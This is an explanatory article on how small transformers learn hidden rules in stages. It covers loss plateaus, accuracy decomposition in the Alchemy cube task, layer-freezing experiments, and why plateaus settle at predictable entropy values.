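# How transformers learn latent structure in stages

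## Latent structure, training curves and what a stage is

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence, such as text, and makes predictions about it. Almost all large language models are transformers. When researchers train a transformer on a task with a hidden rule, its performance often improves in steps. Accuracy stays nearly flat for a long time, rises quickly, and may then flatten again before the next rise. Research on staged learning tries to find out what the network has learned at each plateau, what changes inside it during the plateau, and why accuracy then rises so quickly. Most of the evidence comes from small transformers trained on artificial tasks. Researchers study these in large part because some abilities also seem to appear suddenly in large language models, but how closely the two phenomena are related is an open question.

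### How a transformer learns

The model's input is a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or, in artificial tasks, arbitrary symbols. In next-token prediction, the model receives the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training data already contains the actual next token, so nobody has to label the data.

The usual score for a prediction is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token, measured in nats. A probability of 1 on the right token gives a loss of 0, and a probability of one half gives 0.69. A model with no information does best by spreading its probability evenly over all N options. Its loss is then ln N, which is 0.69 nats for two options, 2.08 for eight and 4.68 for 108. A model that has narrowed the answer down to N equally likely candidates has the same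 loss, so ln N is a useful reference value for reading training curves. Accuracy, the share of cases in which the model's top choice is right, is a cruder measure. If the probability of the right token rises from 0.01 to 0.3 while a wrong token stays at 0.4, the loss falls substantially but accuracy does not change.

Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Gradient descent calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Each shift is a training step, and the learning rate scales its size. Because the procedure uses only the local slope, the weights hardly move where the slope is close to zero, even if a far better solution exists farther away.

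A transformer passes data through a stack of layers. An attention layer has one or more heads. For each position in the sequence, a head assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones, and returns a weighted average of vectors computed from those positions. The weights add up to one and are called the attention pattern. In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) point out that attention typically starts uniform, so in an input of 500 tokens the one that matters begins with about 1/500 of the weight. Most transformers also have feed-forward layers, which process each position separately.

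Stacking layers allows operations that a single layer would struggle with. The standard example is the induction head. Suppose the input contains A followed by B, and A appears again later. A head in the first layer copies the identity of each token into the next position. At the second A, a head in the second layer uses this information to attend to the position whose previous token was A, and predicts the token there, B.

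An induction head is one mechanism behind in-context learning, the ability to solve a task from examples in the input without changing the weights. A typical input lists several worked examples (the support) and then a question (the query). "Learning" can therefore mean either the slow change of weights during training or the use of examples within a single input. Staged curves show learning in the first sense, although the ability that appears at the end of a plateau is often in-context learning.

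### Hidden rules, and why researchers build them

Latent structure is the hidden rule, graph, grammar or process that generates the data. The model receives only the data.

A graph of transitions is perhaps the easiest case to picture. It has a set of states, and each action leads from one state to another, like a metro map that somebody has to reconstruct from reports of single journeys. *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure* (Saha, Aminmansour and Fyshe, 2025) uses a task of this type called Alchemy, in which eight stones sit at the corners of a cube and potions turn one stone into another.

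In a grammar, the latent structure is a tree. In "the dog that chased the cats barks", the verb agrees with "dog" rather than the nearer noun "cats", because "the cats" is part of a clause that modifies "dog". The model receives only the sequence of words, without the tree.

In a Markov chain, the next token depends only on the current one, through a table of probabilities. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) draw a new table for every sequence. Memorising a table is therefore useless, and the model has to estimate the probabilities from the earlier tokens in that sequence.

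A causal graph specifies which earlier position each position depends on. For example, position 5 might depend on position 3 but not on position 4. *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) uses one such graph for all sequences but draws new probabilities for each sequence, so the model can store the graph in its weights but has to infer the probabilities from the context. An ordinary Markov chain is the special case where every position depends on the one just before it. A list of questions and answers is another special case, since each answer depends on its own question.

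Nobody has a full list of the structure in ordinary text, and nobody knows what loss a perfect model of English would reach. In an artificial task, a researcher can work out both. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, use a task with 16 random bits followed by 16 more, where each of the later bits records whether the number of ones among three particular earlier bits is odd or even. No model can predict the random bits. The first isn't counted because nothing comes before it, which leaves 15 unpredictable bits among 32, so the average loss cannot go below (15/32) × ln 2, or about 0.32 nats.

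Knowing two of the three relevant bits doesn't help the model predict an output bit, because the third still determines whether their sum is odd or even. So each of the 16 output bits has a loss of ln 2 until the model finds its rule, and zero afterwards. The average loss should start near 0.67 and fall in 16 drops of roughly 0.02 each if the model finds the rules one at a time.

Losses can also be computed for partial solutions, which are rules that use only some of the available information. Take a Markov chain with two tokens in which A switches to B 5 per cent of the time and B switches to A 15 per cent of the time. Over a long sequence, A makes up three quarters of the tokens. Guessing evenly gives a loss of 0.69 nats per token. Counting how often each token occurs, without regard to order, gives 0.56. The correct rule, which uses the current token to predict the next, gives 0.25. If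 a training curve flattens out near 0.56, the obvious hypothesis is that the model is using token frequencies alone. Edelman and colleagues set out these same strategies in advance for their randomly drawn chains, although they have to approximate the frequency-counting strategy because it has no simple exact formula there.

A rule that matches the model's loss is only a candidate, because two quite different rules can have the same loss. A stronger check compares all the model's predicted probabilities with the rule's. These comparisons are possible because the task is tidy, which is also the main reason for caution about applying the results to language, where structures overlap and no one has written down the partial solutions.

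### Plateaus and stages

A plateau is a stretch of training in which loss or accuracy barely changes. A stage is a rise in performance together with the plateau that follows it. Saha and colleagues define it this way for accuracy. By this definition, the plateau before the first rise is not part of any stage.

Defining a plateau as a stretch where the loss barely falls requires a threshold for "barely". Yoshida and Okada (2020), in *Data-Dependence of Plateau Phenomenon in Learning with Neural Network*, count a network as being on a plateau when the logarithm of its loss falls at less than half the speed it reaches in its final approach to the solution. They define the plateau's height as the median loss over that stretch. A different threshold could give a different number of plateaus for the same run. They also find very long plateaus at such a low loss that they are easy to miss on a plot.

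Averaging can also hide stages. A model's overall loss on text combines its losses on a huge number of small prediction problems. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, note that any specific task is a tiny slice of the model's output distribution, so performance on it can change quickly while the overall loss changes smoothly. A curve averaged over several training runs can also look smooth if the runs jump at different moments.

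### Three ways for a gain to look sudden

Emergence means the sudden appearance of an ability, but sudden along which axis? There are at least three in common use.

- **Training steps.** A researcher follows one run through its checkpoints, the copies of the weights saved along the way.
- **Amount of data.** Each point on the curve is a separate run, trained to the end on a different number of examples.
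- **Model size.** Each point is again a separate run, with a different number of weights.

The number of training steps reflects how many different examples a model has been trained on only if every step uses fresh ones. When training repeats a fixed set, the number of steps can keep growing without any new examples being added.

A model that can be solved with pen and paper shows how different the three curves can be for the same skill. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) represents the strength of each skill as a product of two weights, a × b. During training, each weight grows at a rate proportional to the other, so growth is slow while both are small and speeds up as they increase. It levels off near the target. The skill's strength therefore follows an S-shaped logistic curve, with a long flat start if the initial weights are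 tiny.

The formula for data is different. If a skill needs D examples and the training set holds only d of them, the model learns a share of the skill equal to 1 − √(1 − d/D). Half the examples give 29 per cent of the skill, nine tenths give 68 per cent, and the last tenth supplies the remaining 32 per cent. The curve steepens until the skill is fully learned, then goes flat. The share grows linearly with model size, so if a skill needs four units, one unit gives a quarter of it and two give half.

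Nam and colleagues calibrated these formulas on a small two-layer network that had learned a single skill. The formulas then predicted fairly well when the same kind of network would learn further skills, although the real network changes more abruptly with data than the formula allows. They tested a transformer only on the time axis. Still, the example shows that a curve's shape on one axis can't be inferred from its shape on another, since a sharp rise over training steps is compatible with a linear rise over model size.

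Changes along one axis can also produce an apparent jump along another. Baherwani and colleagues find that larger models acquire abilities earlier on average. Suppose an ability appears at step 100,000 in a small model, 70,000 in a medium one and 50,000 in a large one, and every run stops at step 60,000. Only the large model will have the ability when training ends, which looks like a threshold in model size even though the ability just appears gradually earlier as models grow.

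Chance can have the same effect. Runs that differ only in their seed, the number that fixes the random choices of a training run, may split into clear successes and failures. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) argue that the share of successful seeds can rise gradually with model size, while a plot with one run per size jumps from the failing group to the successful one.

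Some size thresholds are real limits, though. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer cannot solve at a given difficulty without a minimum number of layers, however long it trains. With enough layers, a solution exists, but we can't tell from the threshold whether training will reach it slowly, quickly or after a plateau.

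### A short history

Training plateaus were known decades before transformers. In 1995, Saad and Solla's *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks* analysed a two-layer "student" network that learns to copy a "teacher" network of the same kind. Early in training, the student's hidden units (those between input and output) all become alike, each imitating a mixture of all the teacher's units, and the error stays flat while this lasts. The arrangement is unstable, and tiny differences left over from the random starting weights grow until each student unit specialises in one teacher unit, at which point the error falls. The theory gives the plateau's height (an error of 0.0203 for three hidden units) and predicts that, for small learning rates, halving the rate doubles the plateau's length.

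A symmetry causes the plateaus. Swapping two hidden units doesn't change the output, so at first nothing determines which unit should do which job. Physicists who studied such networks were already describing plateaus as learning stages, for instance in *Functional Optimisation of Online Algorithms in Multilayer Neural Networks*. They also distinguished the effects of training set size from those of training time. *Statistical Physics and Practical Training of Soft-Committee Machines* attributes both an abrupt change at a critical training set size and the plateaus over training time to this symmetry.

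Interest in plateaus later faded, partly because practitioners stopped seeing them. Yoshida and Okada wrote in 2020 that plateaus seldom occurred in recent practical use of neural networks, and they looked for the reason in the statistics of the data.

A second line of work came from psychology. Children tend to learn broad distinctions before fine ones, and their development can reorganise abruptly after long periods of little visible change. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) derives the same pattern for deep linear networks, which are simplified networks whose learning has an exact solution. These networks separate animals from plants first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and they learn each distinction in a rapid transition.

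The subject reached a much larger audience in 2022. In February, Ganguli and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic pointed out that a language model's overall loss falls smoothly and predictably, while particular abilities, such as three-digit addition, appear abruptly. In June, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. Their paper has more than 5,500 citations, according to *Emergence* (2025), a survey of the idea across several sciences. It also set off a dispute over whether the jumps are real or a product of how researchers score the answers.

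The definition concerns model size. Wei and colleagues plotted their curves against training compute and number of parameters, and left out dataset size because many model families used the same number of training examples for every model size. Compute grows with both model size and length of training. Ganguli and colleagues treated training time separately, in a footnote mentioning that single models had shown similar jumps during training on algorithmic tasks.

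## The Alchemy experiments: narrowing the candidates before finding the answer

Alchemy, the task with eight stones on a cube, is useful for studying staged learning because we can count how many answers are still possible at each plateau. Saha and colleagues trained a small transformer on three versions of it. In successful runs, the model first restricts its answers to the stones that appear in its input, then to a smaller group of them, and finally to the correct one. The smaller group depends on the clues in the input, and in one version this makes the order of the stages look backwards.

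### A game turned into a prediction task

Alchemy began as a video game for testing reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by acting and collecting rewards. *Alchemy* (Wang, King and colleagues, 2021) describes the game, in which a player dips stones into potions to raise the stones' value. The potions' effects change with every new game, so the player must work them out by experiment. The better of the paper's two agents scored 156 points per game, compared with 284 for a player that reasons optimally and 146 for one that uses potions at random.

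Saha and colleagues turn Alchemy into a prediction task in which the transformer takes no actions. The support is a written list of what certain potions did to certain stones, and the query is a stone with one or more potions. The transformer has to name the stone that results.

A chemistry is one set of stones and potion effects. In every chemistry, the eight stones sit at the corners of a cube, and the six potions form three opposite pairs: red and green, yellow and orange, pink and turquoise. One potion in each pair moves a stone along one axis of the cube, and the other moves it back. The pairs stay the same, but each potion's axis and direction vary between chemistries, so knowing what the green potion did in one chemistry doesn't help in the next.

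A stone has a colour, a size and a roundness, with three possible values each, and a reward of −3, −1, +1 or +15. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 108 possible stones, and each chemistry contains eight of them. A single potion can change two visible features at once, such as size and roundness. Nobody collects the reward in this version of the task, so it is just another feature, but it depends on the stone's position on the cube. One corner has +15, its three neighbours have +1, the next three corners have −1, and the corner opposite the first has −3. Every potion therefore moves the reward up or down by exactly one level.

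The original game includes chemistries in which some potions have no effect on some stones. Saha and colleagues leave these out and keep 1,571 complete chemistries, in which every stone has three possible moves. They train on 90 per cent of these and test on the rest. The model has four layers with four attention heads each, and about 2 million weights. At the end of the input, it chooses one answer from all 108 stones. Training lasts up to 1,000 epochs, or passes through the training data.

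The three versions differ in what the support contains. In the composition task, it lists all 24 single steps in the chemistry, and the query applies two to five potions in a row. In the withheld-potion task, the support leaves out one pair of potions, and the query uses a potion from that pair. In the decomposition task, the reverse of composition, the support shows only sequences of two to five potions, each with its first and last stone, and the query applies a single potion. Each run uses one version of the task and one hop length, which is the number of potions in a sequence.

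### Splitting accuracy into factors

An accuracy of 12.5 per cent could mean many things. To find out what the model has learned at that point, Saha and colleagues split the accuracy into three factors. Let A be the event that the model's answer is one of the eight stones in the support. Let B be the event that the answer also belongs to some smaller group known to contain the right stone, and C the event that the answer is exactly right. Every answer that satisfies C also satisfies B, and every answer that satisfies B also satisfies A. The chain rule of probability then gives

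P[C] = P[A] × P[B | A] × P[C | A and B].

The middle factor, P[B | A], is the share of in-support answers that fall in the smaller group. The last factor is the share of answers in that group that are exactly right.

This equation holds for any model and any groups nested in this way, so the evidence for stages has to come from when the three factors rise. If the model learned everything at once, they would rise together.

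In the composition task, the smaller group consists of the stones reachable from the query stone in the given number of steps. After two or four steps, the stone must be at one of the three corners two edges away from the start (the task leaves out sequences that return to the start). After three or five steps, the four candidates are the three neighbours and the opposite corner. For two or four steps, a model that guesses evenly among its remaining candidates would score as follows.

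| What the model has learned | In the support | Reachable, if in the support | Right, if reachable | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8/108 | 3/8 | 1/3 | 1/108 |
| Which stones are in the support | 1 | 3/8 | 1/3 | 1/8 |
| Which of those are reachable | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| The exact answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For three or five hops, the middle factor starts at 1/2 and the last at 1/4, so the second plateau should be at 25 per cent rather than 33. The measured factors start near these chance levels and rise to nearly 1 in turn, in the order of the table.

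The word "reachable" may overstate what the model has learned at this stage, because the model could succeed without tracing moves through the graph. The +15 corner and the three −1 corners are always an even number of steps apart, as are the −3 corner and the three +1 corners. After an even number of steps, the reachable stones are the other stones in the query stone's reward group. After an odd number, they are the four stones in the other group. Because the hop length never changes within a run, a model could complete this stage using only the query stone's reward and the rewards in the support, without using the potions. This is an inference from the shape of the cube, not an experimental result.

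### The withheld potion, and an order that looks backwards

Removing one pair of potions leaves 16 of the 24 single steps and splits the cube into two squares of four stones, with no listed move between them. For the query, the model must predict the result of using a potion from the missing pair to move a stone from one square to the other.

The answer is still certain. Within a square, each stone responds to one potion from each of the two remaining pairs, and no other stone in that square responds to the same two. Exactly one stone in the other square responds to those two potions, and that stone is the answer. The model has to match stones across the two squares by the potions they respond to.

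For this task, the natural choice for the smaller group is the half of the cube that contains the answer. The obvious expectation is that the model would first learn the support (an accuracy of 1/8), then the correct half (1/4), and then the exact stone. Saha and colleagues find a different order:

- Between about epochs 20 and 100, the model learns to answer with a stone from the support.
- Between about epochs 100 and 240, the last factor, P[C | A and B], rises steeply. Whenever the model's answer is in the correct half, it is increasingly likely to be the right stone. But the model still doesn't know which half is correct, and P[B | A] stays around 50 per cent or dips below it.
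- Between about epochs 220 and 320, the model learns the correct half, and overall accuracy rises to its final level.

The model learns which stone in the correct half is right before it learns which half is correct. Saha and colleagues explain this by saying that it has learned to guess among the query stone's three neighbours. Two of these are in the query stone's own half, and the third, in the other half, is the answer. A model that picks evenly among them chooses the wrong half two times out of three. When it chooses the correct half, it is always right, since only one neighbour is there. So the last factor goes to 1 while the middle factor falls from 1/2 to 1/3, which accounts for both the early rise and the dip.

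A stone's reward narrows down its possible neighbours. The +15 stone's neighbours are the three +1 stones, and the −3 stone's are the three −1 stones. Reward narrows the options less for the other six stones. For example, one step from a +1 stone leads to the +15 stone or a −1 stone. That leaves four candidates, but one of them is the opposite corner of the cube, not a neighbour. A model that relied on reward alone would be right one time in three for the +15 and −3 stones, and one time in four for the rest.

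Early in training, the measured success rates within these candidate groups are close to 1/3 and 1/4. The last factor also rises sooner for queries that start from +15 or −3. Both results fit the reward explanation, but it can't be complete. For the six stones with middling rewards, the reward rule leaves two candidates in the correct half, the answer and the opposite corner, so the rule alone could raise the last factor only to 1/2. To exceed 1/2, the model must also use some other clue, perhaps how similar the stones look.

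### Removing the reward

A correlation between reward and success doesn't prove that the model uses the reward, so Saha and colleagues retested the checkpoints with the reward information removed. They replaced the reward token with an "unknown" token, replaced its vector with zeros, or stopped every layer from attending to it. They applied each method first to all the rewards in the input and then only to the reward of the query stone.

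Accuracy falls below 10 per cent when every reward is removed from the support. This result is hard to interpret because the reward is part of the answer. Without those rewards, a model has trouble picking the right stone out of 108 even if it gets the colour, size and roundness right.

Removing only the query stone's reward is a more precise test. The support still shows all eight stones in full, but the model can no longer use the starting reward to work out which rewards are one level away. The model can still solve the task, but the last two stages reverse, so the correct half now comes before the exact stone.

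The reversal ties the odd order to one particular token, which is much better evidence than the match between curves. But it doesn't show that the model would have learned in a different order without rewards, because the researchers changed only the input and used the same weights at each checkpoint in both tests. Testing that would require removing the query's reward during training too.

Successful runs are also rare. For each task and hop length, Saha and colleagues trained 54 models, using three seeds and 18 settings of two training parameters. In the withheld-potion task, every run completed the first two stages, but only about 7 per cent, or about four of the 54, reached the third. The published analysis follows the earliest run to converge for each seed, so it covers most of the successful runs but hardly any of the typical ones. The typical model learned the support and learned to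 find likely neighbours, but was still failing to choose the correct half when training stopped at epoch 1,000. The model didn't complete even the first stage at any of the six other learning rates the researchers tried.

### Coarse-to-fine learning as a pattern

Saha and colleagues describe their results as coarse-to-fine learning, in which the model first learns which set contains the answer and then which member of the set it is. This description fits composition well and matches the broad-before-fine order in which deep linear networks learn. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) report that small transformers trained on algorithmic tasks often develop an interpretable partial solution during a plateau, so pausing at an incomplete rule isn't unique to Alchemy.

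The withheld-potion task fits the coarse-to-fine pattern less neatly, because the order depends on which stones count as the coarse set. If the coarse set is the correct half, the model learned the fine distinction first. If it is the query stone's neighbours, the model learned the coarse distinction first, narrowing the candidates to three and then to one. I think the second description is better, because the reward tests support it. But eight stones can be grouped in many ways, so researchers who have already seen the curves will often be able to find a grouping that makes the order coarse-to-fine. The coarse-to-fine claim is more informative when they choose the groups beforehand, or when they can remove the clue that defines a group and see the order change.

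Failed runs also show stages, which provides a partial check on the pattern because nobody selected these runs for their clean curves. In the withheld-potion and composition tasks, and in decomposition with three or four hops, the failed runs that Saha and colleagues examined go through the early stages in the usual order but do not complete the last one.

### Composition and decomposition

In the runs that Saha and colleagues analyse, the model completes each stage of learning at about the same time whether the query has two potions or five, although adding potions might be expected to make composition harder.

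In decomposition, by contrast, the model quickly learns to answer from the support, but its accuracy then stays at 12.5 per cent for a long time. It must next learn which four stones the query potion can lead to, which again make up half of the cube. It learns this later when each support example contains more potions. Once the model knows the half, it soon finds the exact stone, so nearly all of the delay comes from learning the half.

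Saha and colleagues looked for a hidden stage inside the long plateau by defining a larger group of six stones, made up of the four that the potion can lead to plus the query stone's neighbours. If the model were narrowing its answers down gradually, it should have reached these six before the four. Instead, the measures for the two groups rose together. This rules out the group of six as an intermediate stage, but not every other possible group.

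The contrast is less clear than it looks in the learning curves, given the share of runs that reached the final stage and the length of the inputs.

| Hop length | Composition: input tokens | Composition: runs reaching the final stage | Decomposition: support examples | Decomposition: input tokens | Decomposition: runs reaching the final stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 270 | about 30% | 48 | 581 | 100% |
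| 3 | 271 | about 48% | 96 | 1,253 | about 44% |
| 4 | 272 | about 70% | 144 | 2,021 | about 30% |
| 5 | 273 | about 30% | 240 | 3,605 | about 13% |

At two hops, decomposition is much more reliable than composition. Composition is "robust" only in that its fastest runs take about the same time at every hop length. As hops increase, its success rate varies with no obvious trend, while decomposition's falls steadily.

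The inputs also differ in length. Going from two hops to five adds three tokens to a composition input but makes a decomposition input six times as long. Saha and colleagues kept the number of training samples the same across hop lengths, so the amount of data doesn't explain the delay, but input length might.

### Does the cube explain it?

Saha and colleagues suggest that the cube's geometry may be why longer queries don't slow composition down. Working through the geometry supports this suggestion, but the argument that follows is reasoning about the task, not a finding about the trained model.

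On a complete cube, the final position depends only on the last potion used along each axis. Suppose green moves a stone right, red moves it left, yellow moves it up, and turquoise moves it back. A stone starts at the lower left front corner, and the query applies green, yellow, red, turquoise and green. The last potion on the red–green axis is green, so the stone ends on the right. Yellow puts it at the top and turquoise at the back. The first green and the red don't affect the outcome, and finding the answer doesn't require working out the stones in between.

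The support also makes the answer easy to look up. Each potion appears in four of the 24 single steps, and the four resulting stones make up the half of the cube that the potion leads to. Three such halves, one for each axis, have exactly one corner in common. If the query doesn't use an axis, the stone stays on the side of that axis where it started. The model needs at most three of these facts, however long the query is, and it can look them up in parallel.

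Theory supports the idea that transformers can take advantage of this. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) study machines with a finite number of states that change state with each input symbol. One basic type is a memory unit, whose state is whatever value the input last wrote to it. Each axis of the Alchemy cube is a memory unit with two values. They show that a single transformer layer can simulate a memory unit efficiently, without going through the sequence one step at a time. They also find that shallow transformers learn such shortcuts in ordinary training. These results don't carry over directly, because their machines have fixed rules, while an Alchemy model has to read the rules from the support each time.

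The model's depth supports the same conclusion. It has four layers but can solve queries with five potions, so it can't be handling one potion per layer.

In other experiments, longer chains have required much more training data. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small language models on invented facts about people and then asked questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" In their larger dataset, with 500 people and 20 relations, the models needed ten times as many training questions for three-hop questions as for two-hop ones, and a hundred times as many for four-hop ones. The models looked up the intermediate people one at a time, in successively deeper layers. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) still describes tasks of this type as difficult for standard transformers.

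The data needed to learn these chains seems to depend on the number of combinations rather than the number of steps. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions, their model learned four-hop questions from no more data than it had needed for two hops. With 20 relations, each person has 400 two-hop combinations and 160,000 four-hop ones. On the cube, the number grows very slowly. The support sizes in the decomposition task work out to 6, 12, 18 and 30 sequences per starting stone for two to five hops, which is exactly the number of routes that never visit the same corner twice. All of them end at one of three or four stones. Alchemy is therefore an unusually easy test of composition, and its flat learning times are weak evidence about chains in which each link depends on the one before.

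But the same geometry creates a problem for the comparison with decomposition. The last stone in any support sequence must lie in the half that the sequence's last potion leads to. The model could therefore find out where the query potion leads by looking only at the final stones of the support examples that end with that potion. This would work as well for five hops as for two, yet learning the correct half is the step that gets slower as hop length grows.

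The cube gives a good reason why composition isn't delayed, but it doesn't explain why decomposition is. Perhaps the model never finds the last-potion rule in decomposition. Or perhaps it does, but takes longer to find the relevant tokens among 3,605 than among 581, since attention starts out spread over the whole input. Padding the two-hop inputs with irrelevant tokens to the length of the five-hop ones would test the second explanation. If learning slowed by a similar amount, the "asymmetry between composition and decomposition" would mostly be an effect of input length.

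In some of the five-hop failures, the last two stages appear in reverse order, as they do in the withheld-potion task. Saha and colleagues found that eventually all of these models' wrong answers have a reward one level away from the query stone's. Within that group of plausible stones, the models do little better than chance. The researchers suspect that the reward rule has trapped the models in a poor solution. This would be one of several cases in which a shortcut hinders learning of the full rule.

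### Freezing layers during the plateaus

The factors describe the model's answers but not the changes inside it. To find out which parts of the network still need to change after the first stage, Saha and colleagues trained a model normally up to a chosen epoch, then froze the weights of one layer while the rest of the network kept training. They repeated this at ten-epoch intervals for each of the four transformer layers and for the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors.

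They counted a stage as complete when its factor reached 95 per cent and stayed there for three epochs, and compared the time this took with the time in an unfrozen run. They treated differences of up to ten epochs as noise.

In the withheld-potion task, freezing a transformer layer soon after the model had learned the support caused long delays in the later stages of learning. The later the freeze, the shorter the delay, until freezing no longer made a noticeable difference. Saha and colleagues use the term "plasticity window" for the period in which a layer must still be able to change. Freezing disrupted learning the correct half more than learning the exact stone within it, which was delayed for less time. For several of the layers, early freezing often kept the model from learning the correct half within the 1,000 epochs.

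Freezing the embedding layer, by contrast, didn't noticeably delay the exact-match step and had only a limited effect on the correct half, so the effect of freezing depends on which layer is frozen. The vectors for individual tokens are apparently good enough early on, while the layers that combine information across the input still need training. Composition and decomposition give broadly similar results. One exception is the exact-match step in three-hop decomposition, where the transformer layers don't show clearly longer windows than the embedding.

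These experiments show that later stages depend on weight changes made after the first stage, including changes made while overall accuracy is barely moving, but they don't show what those changes are. Freezing a layer might prevent it from developing a specific operation, such as matching stones across the two halves, or it might slow learning by leaving the network fewer adjustable weights. Saha and colleagues also don't identify the circuit (the particular attention heads and connections) that carries out any of the stages.

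## The plateau: partial solutions and hidden progress

The freezing experiments show that a transformer's weights keep changing in useful ways while its accuracy stays almost flat. With tasks simpler than Alchemy, researchers can work out why the loss stops falling at a particular value and measure what builds up in the network before the loss falls again.

### Why the loss stops at a particular value

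A plateau's height is the loss of the best predictor that uses only the information the model has learned to use so far. Call the answer A, and call the part of the input that the model uses B. The model's average loss is then the sum of two terms:

average loss = H(A | B) + mismatch.

The conditional entropy H(A | B) measures how uncertain the answer remains when only B is known. The mismatch is zero when the model's probabilities equal the true frequencies of the answers given B, and positive otherwise. Training can remove the mismatch without the model learning to use anything new. After that, the loss can't fall until the model starts using more of the input, so the curve stays flat.

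If B leaves K equally likely answers, the conditional entropy is ln K. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (Sahasrabudhe, 2026) tests this prediction with a task in which each six-character base string has K possible answers and a two-character selector determines which one is correct. With K = 20, a model that ignores the selector cannot get its loss below ln 20, or 3.00 nats, while a model that uses it can reach zero.

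As predicted, the loss of a small four-layer transformer fell to about ln K within a few hundred steps, stayed there, and later dropped almost to zero. For values of K between 3 and 36, the plateau was on average within about 1 per cent of ln K. A plateau near ln K doesn't prove that the model ignores the selector, so Sahasrabudhe also shuffled the selectors among the examples in a batch. Shuffling made no difference to the loss early in the plateau but raised it sharply after the drop.

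The same reasoning applies to other kinds of loss. In *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024) trained a transformer to fill in the missing entries of 7 × 7 tables of numbers. Each entry is u₁v₁ + u₂v₂, where u₁ and u₂ are hidden numbers for its row and v₁ and v₂ are hidden numbers for its column. The loss is the squared error, so a model with no information about a missing entry minimizes it by predicting the mean, which is zero, and its average error is then the variance of the entry. Each hidden number is uniform between −1 and 1 and has variance 1/3, so each product has variance 1/9 and their sum has variance 2/9, or about 0.222.

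During the plateau, the model copied the entries it could see and answered zero for the missing ones. Its measured error on the missing entries was 0.2236. The model also copied the token for 0.44 when that token replaced the "missing" marker. It began to calculate missing entries only at about step 15,000, when the loss suddenly dropped.

These calculations give the possible heights of plateaus, but not which plateaus will occur. Sahasrabudhe also tried a version with two selectors, one choosing among five groups and the other among the four answers in each group. A model that learned one selector first would pause at ln 4 (1.39 nats) or ln 5 (1.61 nats). Instead, the loss went straight from 3.0 nats to nearly zero. So a model won't necessarily narrow the answers step by step, as in Alchemy, even when a useful intermediate rule exists. Artificial grammars do produce a series of plateaus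 at calculated entropies as the training set grows, according to *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026).

### How long the wait lasts

Sahasrabudhe measured the wait as the number of steps until the loss first fell below half of ln K, where K is the number of candidate answers for each base string. When the total number of training examples was fixed, K did not affect the wait. It was about 1,600 steps with 10,000 examples and about 3,950 steps with 20,000, whether K was 5, 10, 20 or 36. The amount of ambiguity therefore determines the plateau's height but not its length, which depends on the size of the dataset.

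Across ten dataset sizes from 3,000 to 36,000 examples, the wait grew roughly as D^1.19, where D is the number of examples. An exponent of 1 would mean that the model needs the same number of passes through its data at every dataset size. At 128 examples per step, the reported waits equal about 19 passes for the smallest dataset and 31 for the largest. Most of the increase therefore comes from each pass taking longer, and Sahasrabudhe leaves the rest unexplained. There are equations for a plateau's length in simplified models of attention, but this exponent is only a fit to measurements.

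The fit is also uncertain. A separate comparison of architectures in the same paper gives an exponent of 1.70 for a transformer. Most of the results come from a single seed, and in the settings where Sahasrabudhe ran three seeds, the standard deviation of the wait was between 22 and 71 per cent of its mean. The finding that K doesn't matter is based on two dataset sizes.

Noise lengthened the plateau. Each training step estimates the slope of the loss from a small batch of examples, so its direction is partly random, and a higher learning rate increases this noise. When Sahasrabudhe raised the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.002, the plateau grew from 2,100 steps to 7,550. At 0.005, the model failed to converge. If the model were stuck in a dip in the loss surface, the noise should have helped it get out. Sahasrabudhe concludes that noise keeps the weights near the partial solution, and measurements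 of the surface's curvature suggest a saddle point rather than a dip.

The evidence from batch size is weaker, although smaller batches are a cleaner way to add noise because they don't change the learning rate. The model needed 742,000 examples to leave the plateau with batches of 32, compared with about 410,000 with batches of 128 or 256. But it needed 512,000 with batches of 512, which add even less noise. Each setting was run with only one seed, so differences of this size could be partly due to chance.

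The selector starts to affect the model's answers well before the loss drops. Sahasrabudhe counted the selector as in use once shuffling it raised the loss by more than 0.1 nats in three successive checks. On average, this happened about halfway through the wait. The thresholds account for part of this lead, since the wait counts as over only once the loss has fallen by 1.5 nats at K = 20. Some progress was also visible in the accuracy, which halfway through the wait was 15.4 per cent with ten candidates and 8.3 per cent with twenty, where guessing would give 10 and 5.

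At that point, the model had not reached 80 per cent accuracy on any of the 200 base strings in the test. After one and a half times the wait, it had reached that accuracy on 99 per cent of them with K = 10 and 87 per cent with K = 20. We'd expect this if the model was learning one shared operation, using the selector to choose an answer, rather than memorising the strings one by one.

Sahasrabudhe attributes the operation largely to one attention head in the first layer. Switching this head off in the middle of the drop raised the loss by 1.72 nats at K = 20, compared with 1.07 for the next most important head. But at K = 10, all four heads in the layer mattered about equally. Before the drop, switching off any single head changed the loss by at most about 0.02 nats, so there is little direct evidence that this head was forming during the plateau.

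### Repeated outputs and parallel hidden states

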